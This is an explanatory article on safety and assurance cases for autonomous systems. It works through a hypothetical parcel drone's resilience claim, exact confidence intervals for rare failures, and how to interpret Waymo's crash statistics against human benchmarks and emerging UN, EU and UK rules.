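# Resilience of autonomous systems to rare failures: using quantified uncertainty in assurance cases

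## Rare failures, assurance cases and uncertainty

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated safety claim in a stated use. Engineers have long written such cases, usually called "safety cases", for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and they now write them for driverless cars, drones and underwater robots. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which require manufacturers to demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). While the forum was drafting the rules, Japan's representative explained that they rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

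The hardest claims to argue concern rare failures, which are safety-relevant failures that engineers expect so seldom that the available testing or operation shows few or none. For example, if a drone might fall onto a street once in several million flights, its makers have almost no such failures to study, but somebody still has to decide whether it may fly.

### The parts of an assurance case

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, names three elements of an assurance case: a claim that states the property to be assured, evidence about the system, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. A large claim splits into sub-claims, each supported by evidence or further sub-claims.

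A hypothetical drone carries parcels across a town. The top claim in its assurance case might be that, in daylight, on permitted routes and in wind below its limit, the drone injures people on the ground no more often than a stated rate. Three sub-claims could support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The drone seldom loses control in flight | Flight logs, simulation | Future flights resemble the logged ones |
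| After losing control, it nearly always comes down without hitting anyone | Tests of the emergency landing | Whatever disabled the drone has not also disabled the landing system |
| The operator flies only on permitted routes and in permitted weather | Dispatch records, wind readings | Wind at the depot matches wind along the route |

The argument that connects the rows is that the drone can hurt somebody on the ground only by losing control and then failing to come down safely, so limits on both also limit injuries. A reviewer might object that a parcel could come loose over a pavement while the drone is flying normally. Such an objection is a defeater, a stated reason why a claim or a step in the case might be wrong. This one is valid, so the engineers have to add a sub-claim about the parcel latch. In a similar aviation example from Rushby, an engineer who argues that some element is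 safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them must also assume that no other mode exists.

An assurance case does not prove its conclusion, however many objections the engineers answer. Rushby calls such arguments inductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. Engineers have no generally accepted way to measure how strong an inductive argument is, although several methods for scoring confidence exist.

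Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the three usually cited: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. In 1972, a British government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Piper Alpha, where 167 people died, brought the approach to the offshore industry. The safety case regulations of 1992 implemented some of the main recommendations of the inquiry into the disaster, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) by HSE, Britain's safety regulator. Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade,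 though this comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes in those years.

Safety cases gained an explicit argument only later. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor design that used computers for more functions, including the emergency shutdown. Safety cases were then essentially narratives about the plant, and the engineers found no good way to fit computers into them. They began to require an argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals.

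### Why rare failures are hard for autonomous systems

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why testing alone cannot show that critical failures are rare enough. On an airliner, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing have to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the best prediction gives it about an even chance of running that long again without failing. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would therefore need about a billion hours of failure-free testing. That is about 115,000 years, and testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

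Driverless cars have driven far enough to give useful evidence about common events such as crashes, but much less about deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That rate implies more than sixty crashes, enough to support a comparison. By September 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so average human drivers would have had about three in that distance, though the comparison is rough because Waymo's streets differ from the national mix of roads. A fleet that met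 a target of one fatal accident per billion miles would probably have none in 271 million miles, but a fleet with three times that rate would also have a good chance of having none.

Airliners meet their target because engineers understand the design in near-complete detail and use testing to support that understanding. This approach is much harder to apply to autonomous systems.

One reason is the environment. Driverless cars work in an open context, which *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) defines as an environment that engineers cannot fully specify at design time because it is too complex, too unpredictable or still changing. Gaps in knowledge lead to gaps in the requirements, and then in the testing. Dangerous cases also tend to occur under unusual combinations of conditions. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial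 equipment, gives the example of one car following another. Hard braking by the lead car is harmless at most combinations of distance and speed, but it causes a collision near the edge of safe operation. Random tests drawn from ordinary driving mostly cover the harmless combinations. An older machine also had an operator who could notice that conditions had left the safe range. Gorman and Payne (2019) point out in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* that a ship or drone on a long unattended voyage has to cope with such conditions on its own.

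Learned components add a second difficulty. To make a driverless car recognise pedestrians, developers train a neural network on examples, and no line of the resulting program defines a pedestrian. A reviewer therefore cannot read and check it as they would conventional flight software. Bloomfield and Rushby judge the necessary understanding of such components infeasible at present. They would place less trust in them and surround them with simpler systems that engineers can assure by conventional means. They concede that a simpler system guarding a self-driving car must also detect other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning too.

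A classical safety case assumes a fixed configuration and stays largely valid until the next design change. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that many AI applications depend on models from outside suppliers, who may update them without notice. They are writing mainly about generative AI, and a drone maker may well control its own updates. Even so, every update raises the question of how much the hours flown on the old version still count as evidence for the new one.

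### A failure rate and the confidence in it

Suppose one robot has failed once in 1,000 hours of operation, and another has failed 100 times in 100,000 hours. The point estimate of the failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure (the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred), so it is one per 1,000 hours for both. But one more or one fewer failure by chance would have doubled the first robot's estimate or reduced it to zero, while changing the second's by only 1%.

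A complete statement about a robot's reliability includes both a failure rate and a level of confidence, which describes how well the evidence supports the statement about that rate. For example, engineers might state with 99.9% confidence that the probability of failure on a flight is no greater than one in 10,000. People easily confuse the two numbers and take this to mean that the robot is "99.9% safe". But high confidence doesn't imply a low failure rate, since engineers can also be almost certain that a drone is dangerous.

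The two numbers reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that remains even when the true rate is known. An operator may know from decades of weather records that one afternoon in fifty brings gusts too strong for the drone, but not whether a particular afternoon next spring will be one of them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence can reduce it. If nobody knows whether a batch of motors has a weak bearing, a mechanic can take some apart to check.

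Uncertainty about a failure rate is epistemic, and further exposure narrows it. An interval calculation captures this uncertainty but not the doubt about whether the calculation fits the world. DNV describes a method for bounding failure probabilities and notes that the bound depends on whether the simulator or test setup reflects the real system well enough and whether the assumed mix of operating conditions is appropriate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), in its account of Assurance 2.0, the form of assurance case that Bloomfield and Rushby favour, also includes uncertainty about whether the top claim is the right one. In the loose parcel example, a million further flight hours could narrow the estimate for loss of control while the latch remained just as neglected.

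Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, look for gaps in assurance between AI-based autonomous systems and conventional safety-critical ones. They analyse the causes of uncertainty in the assurance argument and attribute the uncertainty that cannot be eliminated to the complexity of the environment and of the system. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes both sources for automated driving: the environment is unpredictable and not completely known, and the system is itself complex, has to make decisions from incomplete information and may use non-deterministic algorithms.

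As a partial remedy, Burton and colleagues recommend causal models of the environment and the system. Engineers can use these models to make more rigorous statements about whether their safety requirements are complete and consistent. For the parcel drone, a model might show that low sun can cause camera glare, which can cause the drone to miss a power line. If the requirements cover rain and fog but not low sun, a reviewer can then find the omission before the drone encounters those conditions. Burton and colleagues expect their proposals to close the gaps only partly. Because some uncertainty will remain, they consider it essential to revisit the assurance argument repeatedly and to be open about how strong its claims are.

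### Reliability, safety and resilience

Engineers distinguish a fault, such as a design mistake or a broken part, from the error it produces in the system's internal state, and both from a failure, which occurs when the system departs from its expected behaviour. Reliability is the probability that the system performs as expected when somebody uses it. Safety concerns harm. Resilience is the ability to keep or regain safe operation after a disturbance or failure, including by stopping safely. (Bloomfield and Rushby use the word more narrowly, for recovery from an unsafe failure, and call the safe halt of a broken-down train "failure management".)

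A more reliable system can also be more dangerous, as an example with two invented driverless shuttles shows. The first has a camera that often gets dirty, which causes a failure on one trip in 100, but all but one in 10,000 of these failures end in a safe stop. The second fails on only one trip in 10,000, but half of its failures are unrecovered because its steering locks, meaning that it neither resumes safe operation nor reaches a safe stop in time. The first shuttle therefore has one unrecovered failure per million trips, and the second has one per 20,000. If the accidents are equally severe, the second shuttle is fifty times more dangerous even though it fails a hundredth as often.

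The first shuttle's good result depends on the figure for recovery, which is itself a claim about a rare failure. Its operator would expect to wait a million trips to see one failed recovery. The shuttle stops whenever it is uncertain, and passengers may not tolerate that for so long. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns against making systems safe by constraining them until they are no longer meaningfully autonomous, and this shuttle comes close to that.

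What counts as a safe stop also varies between systems. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) distinguishes fail-safe systems, which enter a predefined safe state and cease to function, from fail-operational systems, which continue at full performance, and from designs that continue at reduced capacity. A shuttle can pull over, but a drone cannot safely switch off its motors above a crowd. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that stopping immediately can be unsafe for a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous, so the right response may be to retreat, set the load down or hand over to a human. Bloomfield and Rushby recall an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a self-driving Cruise taxi. The taxi had not caused the first collision, but it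 added to the harm by dragging the victim for several yards.

Making a system more resilient can also make it less reliable. According to *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026), backup parts add components and interactions that can go wrong, and an organisation that concentrates on graceful recovery may pay too little attention to avoiding disturbances. Failure and recovery should therefore be estimated together, for the same design and conditions.

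### The order of the work

To make a rare-failure claim, engineers first specify the failure, the operating conditions, whether the rate is per flight or per hour, and how soon the system must recover. They need these details to decide which flights and tests count as evidence, and then use that scarce evidence to estimate an interval for the failure rate. Next they check the assumptions behind the interval, especially whether past operation resembles future operation. They combine the failure estimate with the recovery estimate, allowing for causes that could both trigger the failure and prevent recovery, and record the result in the assurance case alongside the defeaters that threaten it. After the drone enters service, they update the claim because each flight adds exposure and each software change may invalidate some of the earlier evidence.

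## Stating a resilience claim that can be tested

Nobody could use a flight log to disprove the claim that "the drone is resilient". If the drone got lost and landed in a garden, its makers could still count the landing as a success, and they could blame a collision with a parked car on exceptional wind. To make the claim testable, they have to decide in advance which outcomes would count against it.

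In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) state a testable claim about an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. They claim that its nose wheel stays within two metres of the centreline, an objective drawn from interviews with professional pilots. This is easier to test than a claim that the aircraft taxis safely, because any larger measured distance is a violation. A separate claim covers veering off the runway, with half the runway's width as its limit. Neither claim rules out hitting an obstacle, such as a parked truck.

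### The parts of the claim

A claim about a rare failure needs more parts than this, because a single measurement cannot establish a rate. Suppose the makers of the parcel drone want to claim that it copes with losing track of its position.

The engineers first define a loss of position, which begins when the drone's estimated position is more than 10 metres from its true position or when the drone has no estimate. They establish the true position afterwards from a separate recorder, because counting only the losses that the navigation software reported would miss every case in which the software assigned high confidence to a wrong position.

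The claim should also specify severity. In 2026 the engineering association SAE proposed that, under the UN guidance for driverless vehicles, a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one within the declared operating domain (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). A drone that loses its position for a second and then recovers does no harm, but one that never recovers could crash onto a street. The makers therefore set their limit on unrecovered losses of position, and they count each one whether or not it injures anybody. Injuries would be rarer still and would depend partly on who was nearby.

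The exposure unit is the flight hour. In its comments on the UN rules, Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, argues for recording exposure because crash counts without the miles driven cannot support an informed judgement of safety. It also wants crash reports to record whether the vehicle was outside its operating domain, whether a relevant system had failed and whether the vehicle had tried to reach a safe stop. An engineer would need the same details to test a claim about recovery.

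The operating domain determines which flight hours and failures count when testing the claim. If the drone loses position in a gale above its wind limit, neither the failure nor the hours flown in the gale count. The failure does count against the separate claim that the operator flies only in permitted weather. The makers must fix these exclusions before they look at the failures, because otherwise they could exclude any failure by finding something unusual about the conditions that day.

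A claim also applies to a particular software version. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, provides for an identification number for the safety-relevant software. An update can affect resilience even when it seems unrelated to recovery. Campean, Kabir and colleagues warn in *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2021) that new features often draw on existing resources and so connect parts of a machine that were previously separate. For example, if an update made the drone's landing software depend on its mapping software, one fault could disable both.

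The physical situation should determine the time allowed for recovery. The EU regulation defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, but this definition doesn't set a deadline for reaching that state. Suppose the drone's routes have 40 metres of clear space on either side. The drone may already be 10 metres off course when the event begins, and it then drifts at up to one metre per second. It therefore has 30 seconds to regain its position or land under control on clear ground. A recovery after 35 seconds counts as a failure, even if the drone hit nothing.

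Finally, the makers choose a limit and the confidence with which they must show that the drone meets it.

| Part | The drone's claim |
|---|---|
| Event | Position wrong by more than 10 metres, or unknown |
| Severity | Unrecovered losses only, with or without injury |
| Exposure unit | Flight hour |
| Operating domain | Daylight, permitted routes, wind below the limit |
| Software | Version 3 |
| Time allowed for recovery | 30 seconds |
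| Limit | 0.00001 unrecovered losses per flight hour |
| Confidence | 95% |

The limit amounts to one unrecovered loss per 100,000 flight hours. If the makers saw no unrecovered losses in 1,000 hours, they would have too little evidence to support the claim but no reason to reject it. Five unrecovered losses in 100,000 hours would be strong evidence against the claim, because a drone exactly at the limit would have less than a 0.4% chance of five or more.

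### Choosing the unit, the benchmark and the average

The rate of failures per hour can improve without the drone becoming more reliable. Suppose most losses of position happen just after take-off, when rooftops block the satellite signals, and the operator moves from 15-minute to 30-minute flights. The number of losses per flight hardly changes, but the rate per hour falls by almost half. A rate per flight is more informative here, while a rate per hour suits failures that build up with time in the air. The makers of this drone use hours, so they should also report the average flight length.

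The person relying on the machine may care about a longer period than a single trip. Campean and colleagues give the example of a family that needs a driverless car to take a child to school for the whole school year. If each trip independently has a 99.9% chance of going well, the chance that all 190 trips in the year go well is only about 83%.

A claim can also set either an absolute limit or one relative to human drivers. The EU regulation defines risk as unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operating domain. A comparison makes the target easier to explain, but someone has to choose which kind of human driver to use. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on three candidates: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average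 driver. Respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else.

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes the careful and competent driver as the safety standard in its draft principles. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics don't separate careful and competent drivers from the rest. The consultation document cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, but treats this only as evidence that the cars outperform an average driver. Consumer Reports objects that comparing the cars with a hypothetical driver is not enough unless regulators also set objective criteria for the comparison.

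One way to supply such criteria is to test behaviour. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An examiner can watch a car and mark it against that standard. The British government goes further, reasoning that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, collectively, be as safe as such drivers. That inference is weak for rare failures, because a car could drive impeccably through a long examination and still have a fault that appears once in ten million miles.

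There is no long record of human-flown parcel deliveries to compare the drone with, so its makers use an absolute limit. They don't have to estimate a human failure rate, but they do have to justify the limit, for instance by deriving it from the rate of injuries on the ground that the regulator will accept.

The limit can apply to the fleet's average or to each condition separately. Suppose a drone fleet spends 90% of its hours over suburbs, with two unrecovered losses per million hours, and 10% over a dense town centre, with 80 per million. The average is 9.8 per million, just inside the limit of 10, but people in the centre are exposed to eight times the permitted rate. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* discusses similar problems for driverless cars, including the law commissions' recommendation against transferring risk to vulnerable groups. Under the UK's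 draft principles, vehicles should likewise avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

Separate limits protect people better but need much more evidence. If a tenth of the flying is over the town centre, it takes ten times as long to gather the same number of hours there. The parcel drone's claim uses the average over its permitted routes, so its makers need to record how many hours it flies on each route. A change in that mix could invalidate the result.

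### Published measures of resilience

The drone's measure, unrecovered losses per hour, is one of several that engineers could use. Gorman and Payne distinguish a disturbance, such as a blocked satellite signal, from a disruption, the loss of capability that may follow. They measure prevention by how much less often a given disruption occurs, response by how far the system limits the capacity it loses, and recovery by how much capacity returns and how quickly. These measures help engineers see where a design is weak, but one can improve while another worsens. For example, a software change might halve the number of position losses but lengthen each recovery from 20 seconds to 40. With a 30-second deadline, that change makes the drone much less resilient, because every loss now counts as unrecovered.

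Smith and Allensworth (2019), in *Quantifying System Resilience Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment Techniques*, express resilience as a single probability that a mission succeeds despite disruptions. They draw a diagram that starts with a disruption and branches on questions such as whether the system still works and whether it can recover. Each answer has a probability, and each path ends in an outcome. Their example is a laser attack on a satellite. They estimate the probability that the satellite's body survives with a fault tree, which traces a failure back to combinations of smaller ones. They use physics models for the probability that its optical sensor survives, and expert opinion for the probability that a heater can clean the sensor afterwards. The mission can still succeed if the satellite recovers within a time limit.

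Smith and Allensworth report the result as a probability distribution because two designs may have the same average even though engineers know far more about one than the other. Part of the uncertainty comes from the models themselves, and part from inputs such as the expert's belief about the heater, which may be hard to test.

A drone that lands gently on a football pitch has failed its mission without hurting anyone. Smith and Allensworth's diagram separates a safe shutdown from an accident, so engineers can use the same method for a safety claim by adding up only the paths that end in accidents.

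Campean and colleagues describe resilience through three attributes: robustness (keeping performance near the expected level), adaptability (recovering through changes the system makes itself) and flexibility (changing with outside help). They propose that a machine should issue digital certificates of its resilience for a particular mission, based on its current condition, and update them as it operates. A drone with a worn motor might then issue a certificate for a short flight but not a long one. The proposal is conceptual, and they leave validation to later work. Still, it suggests an improvement to the parcel drone's claim, which has no maintenance condition. The makers could add a limit on motor wear to the operating domain.

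### What regulators and standards require

The UN rules for driverless vehicles consist of two instruments. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicle types before sale. The forum voted for it in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. The second is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States consider incorporating into their own law.

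The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems are both based on a safety case, and their general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft GTR doesn't prescribe a single performance metric. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a summary of the draft by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment among the provisions, but no statement of statistical uncertainty.

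Manufacturers therefore have considerable freedom. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed amendment to the UN guidance would have them explain how they determine and apply the human benchmark, without presuming that any one approach is better. One company could argue from crash rates and another from behaviour in selected scenarios, and a regulator would have no common scale for comparing their arguments. GlobalAutoRegs also records that the European Commission proposed amendments in October 2026 that would make some of this more measurable. They include objective criteria for classifying incidents and an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

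The freedom also makes independent review more important. Under type approval, an authority examines the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers mostly certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports warns that a safety case could become a documentation exercise without independent assessment.

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk, and its application form has an entry for the manufacturer's acceptance criteria. Two voluntary documents also address safety. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case and leaves pass/fail performance criteria to others. ISO/TS 5083, an international technical specification, gives guidance on designing and validating automated driving systems.

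Britain's ten draft principles for self-driving vehicles require them, among other things, to obey traffic law, respond to hazards and stay within their design limits. None includes a numerical target or a required confidence level. The government considered a target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. It said that early deployments will be too small for statistically significant conclusions, that safety varies between types of road, and that police records may not represent the full range of collisions. It also said that collision figures arrive too late to help officials decide whether to authorise a new vehicle. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

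These are good reasons not to demand proof of a very low crash rate before the first car is on the road, but weaker reasons to leave out uncertainty altogether. A manufacturer with little data can still calculate an interval, and a wide one would show officials how much they were taking on trust.

### The evidence for the drone

The drone's makers have two sets of evidence. Version 3 has flown 100,000 hours within its operating domain and lost its position four times, recovering within 30 seconds each time. The engineers also ran 60 recovery tests over an empty field, blocking or corrupting the position signal in flight, and the drone passed them all.

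The flights give a point estimate of 0.00004 losses of position per hour, which is four times the limit for unrecovered losses, so the claim depends on recovery. No loss has gone unrecovered so far, but a drone exactly at the limit would have about a 37% chance of no unrecovered losses in 100,000 hours. The 60 tests add evidence about recovery, but only from the kinds of signal failure that the engineers thought to stage. They would not include a power fault that disabled both the navigation receiver and the landing camera.

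## Why one failure rate is not enough, and how to compute an interval

The parcel drone has flown 100,000 hours without an unrecovered loss of position, so the point estimate of its loss rate is zero per hour. The estimate was also zero after the first afternoon of flying, so it doesn't reflect how much stronger the evidence is now. It also doesn't reflect the possibility that the drone could still fail. An upper bound on the rate reflects both, because it stays above zero and falls as failure-free hours accumulate.

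### The bound after no failures

Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate and independently of one another. (Real flights may break this assumption, for instance if many drones share a bad batch of motors.) The chance of seeing no failures is then

exp(−rate × exposure)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the drone had one unrecovered loss per 10,000 hours on average, its chance of flying 100,000 hours without one would be about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers can dismiss that rate. They cannot dismiss the limit itself, one per 100,000 hours, at which the chance is 37%. The 95% upper bound lies between the two, at the rate that would give a clean record a 5% chance:

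exp(−rate × exposure) = 0.05

rate = −ln(0.05) / exposure = 2.996 / exposure

If no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the exposure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is 2.996 rounded up.

For the drone, the bound is 0.00003 unrecovered losses per hour, three times the limit of 0.00001. The makers have therefore not shown their claim, even though no unrecovered loss has occurred. To lower the bound to the limit, they would need a total of about 300,000 hours without such a loss on the same software version. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and they would need about 460,000 hours.

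Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain this kind of confidence in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. To state such a probability, the engineers would also need a prior, which describes what they believed about the rate before the flights.

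A safe drone can easily fail to fly 300,000 hours without an unrecovered loss. Its chance of succeeding is only 22% if its true loss rate is half the limit, and 74% if the rate is a tenth of the limit. The makers should calculate this chance before they commit to the test flights, because a design that only just meets the limit will probably not pass.

### Intervals for a few failures

The same reasoning works when there have been some failures. With a constant rate and independent failures, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, whose average is the rate multiplied by the exposure. The 95% upper bound after k failures is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer would be 5%:

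sum over i from 0 to k of exp(−m) × mⁱ / i! = 0.05, where m = rate × exposure

When k is zero, only the term exp(−m) remains, which is the earlier formula. For other values of k there is no such simple solution, but a spreadsheet can calculate m as half the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom. A lower bound is the rate below which k or more failures would be too unlikely.

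The table gives the results as numbers of failures. Dividing them by the exposure turns them into rates.

| Failures seen | One-sided 95% upper bound | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 to 3.69 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.24 to 7.22 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.62 to 8.77 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 1.09 to 10.24 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 1.62 to 11.67 |

The drone lost its position four times and recovered each time. The two-sided interval for the rate of these losses runs from about 0.00001 to 0.0001 per hour, and its upper end is more than nine times its lower end. After a first unrecovered loss, the makers would need about 474,000 hours in total, instead of 300,000, to support the same limit.

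Statisticians call these intervals exact because they use the Poisson distribution itself rather than a bell-curve approximation. The usual approximation, the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, would give 0.08 to 7.92 for four failures, which is too low at both ends. For zero failures, it would give an interval of no width. Exact intervals usually cover the true value somewhat more often than the stated 95%, because failures come in whole numbers.

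A recovery test is different from an hour of flying, since each test either passes or fails. The number of failures in n tests follows a binomial distribution, and the matching exact interval is named after Clopper and Pearson. Its upper bound is the failure probability p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n tests would be 5%. For the drone's 60 successful recovery tests, the equation is

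(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 4.9%. Even after 60 successes out of 60, then, the drone might fail to recover about one time in 20. With a single failure among the 60, the bound would rise to 7.7%. The four recoveries in service prove very little by themselves: four successes out of four are compatible with a failure probability as high as 53%.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The makers claim that the drone's unrecovered losses are no more frequent than a limit. Only a rate above the limit would make this claim false, so they can use a one-sided bound and put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is higher, and the makers would need about 369,000 clean hours to bring it below the limit.

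Researchers often prefer two-sided intervals when they compare two rates, because the difference could go either way. One-sided and two-sided intervals are both legitimate, but the makers have to choose before they see the data, because in a close case, such as one in Waymo's record, one interval can support the claim while the other does not.

### Serious crashes in Waymo's record

Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars beside benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. Its data to June 2026 cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. The most severe category covers crashes in which police recorded someone as killed or incapacitated, whoever was at fault. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 94.82% below the benchmark, which Waymo equates to 55 fewer crashes than average human drivers would have had.

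These two figures are enough to work out Waymo's crash count. If 55 crashes are 94.82% of the human total, human drivers would have had 58 crashes, and Waymo had 58 − 55 = 3. The percentages for individual cities fit one crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

The exact two-sided interval for three crashes in 271.3 million miles is 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles. The benchmark for human drivers is 0.21, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99% if the benchmark is right. Three crashes are too few to estimate the reduction more precisely, but they are enough to show that the rate is lower, because human drivers would have had about 57 crashes over the same distance at the benchmark rate.

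Waymo's page shows a rate of 0.00 and a reduction of 100% for each of the three areas where it had no serious crashes. The evidence behind these identical figures differs considerably between the areas.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Human benchmark, per million miles | One-sided 95% upper bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval | Chance of no crashes at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
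| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.055 | Under 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.142 | 0.175 | 2.8% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 15% |

In Los Angeles the bound is less than a third of the benchmark, so the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes there than human drivers. In Atlanta the bound is well above the benchmark. Human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same distance, and quite often none. Waymo would need about 13.6 million miles there without a serious crash to get the one-sided bound below the benchmark.

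Austin's result depends on the choice of interval. The same data give a one-sided bound below the benchmark and a two-sided limit just above it. A fleet of average human drivers would have had a 2.8% chance of such a record, which is below the 5% cutoff for the one-sided bound but above the 2.5% cutoff for the two-sided limit. Waymo's published error bars are two-sided, so by its own convention it has not yet shown that it has fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Austin.

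Small counts can also produce alarming headlines. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, which published *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, compared Waymo's national record with that of New York's for-hire drivers. Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* reports that they found Waymo's cars cause serious or fatal crashes at 1.5 times the for-hire rate. The Waymo rate is again based on three crashes. Even if the for-hire rate were known exactly, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the comparison cannot establish which fleet is safer.

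The word "cause" is also wrong for at least one of the three. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes an empty Waymo that was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a human driver hit the line of stopped cars at 98 miles per hour. A crash rate of this kind measures how often the cars are involved in crashes, regardless of who caused them. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

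The rate can also leave out harm. One of the 78 began when a Waymo that was not qualified for motorways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in a lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, but nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo's safety comparison excludes crashes without contact because police databases do not list untouched vehicles for human drivers either. That rule keeps the comparison fair, but it would exclude this stop, which is the kind of failed recovery that matters for resilience.

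### How far to trust the human benchmark

Waymo's intervals also allow for chance variation in the human crash counts, but this hardly affects them because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. Waymo showed this by taking 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million of its own miles and varying the human mileage in the comparison. The interval barely changed beyond about 100 million human miles.

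Systematic errors in the benchmark matter more, and they do not shrink as the miles accumulate. Ride-hailing cars spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often. In October 2024, Waymo began to weight the benchmark by where its cars drive. This raised the human crash rates by 18% to 29%, depending on the type of crash (Waymo, 2025). The weighting is reasonable, but crash rates also rise late at night, and Waymo has no human mileage data by time of day to adjust for that.

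Unreported crashes are another source of doubt. The US road safety regulator estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises its human benchmark for injuries to compensate. Waymo concedes that it is hard to put an interval on this correction and that the true figure may vary between cities. In September 2026 Waymo announced 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the reduction would be roughly 510 crashes, or about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, although it would have raised the human crash rate there too.

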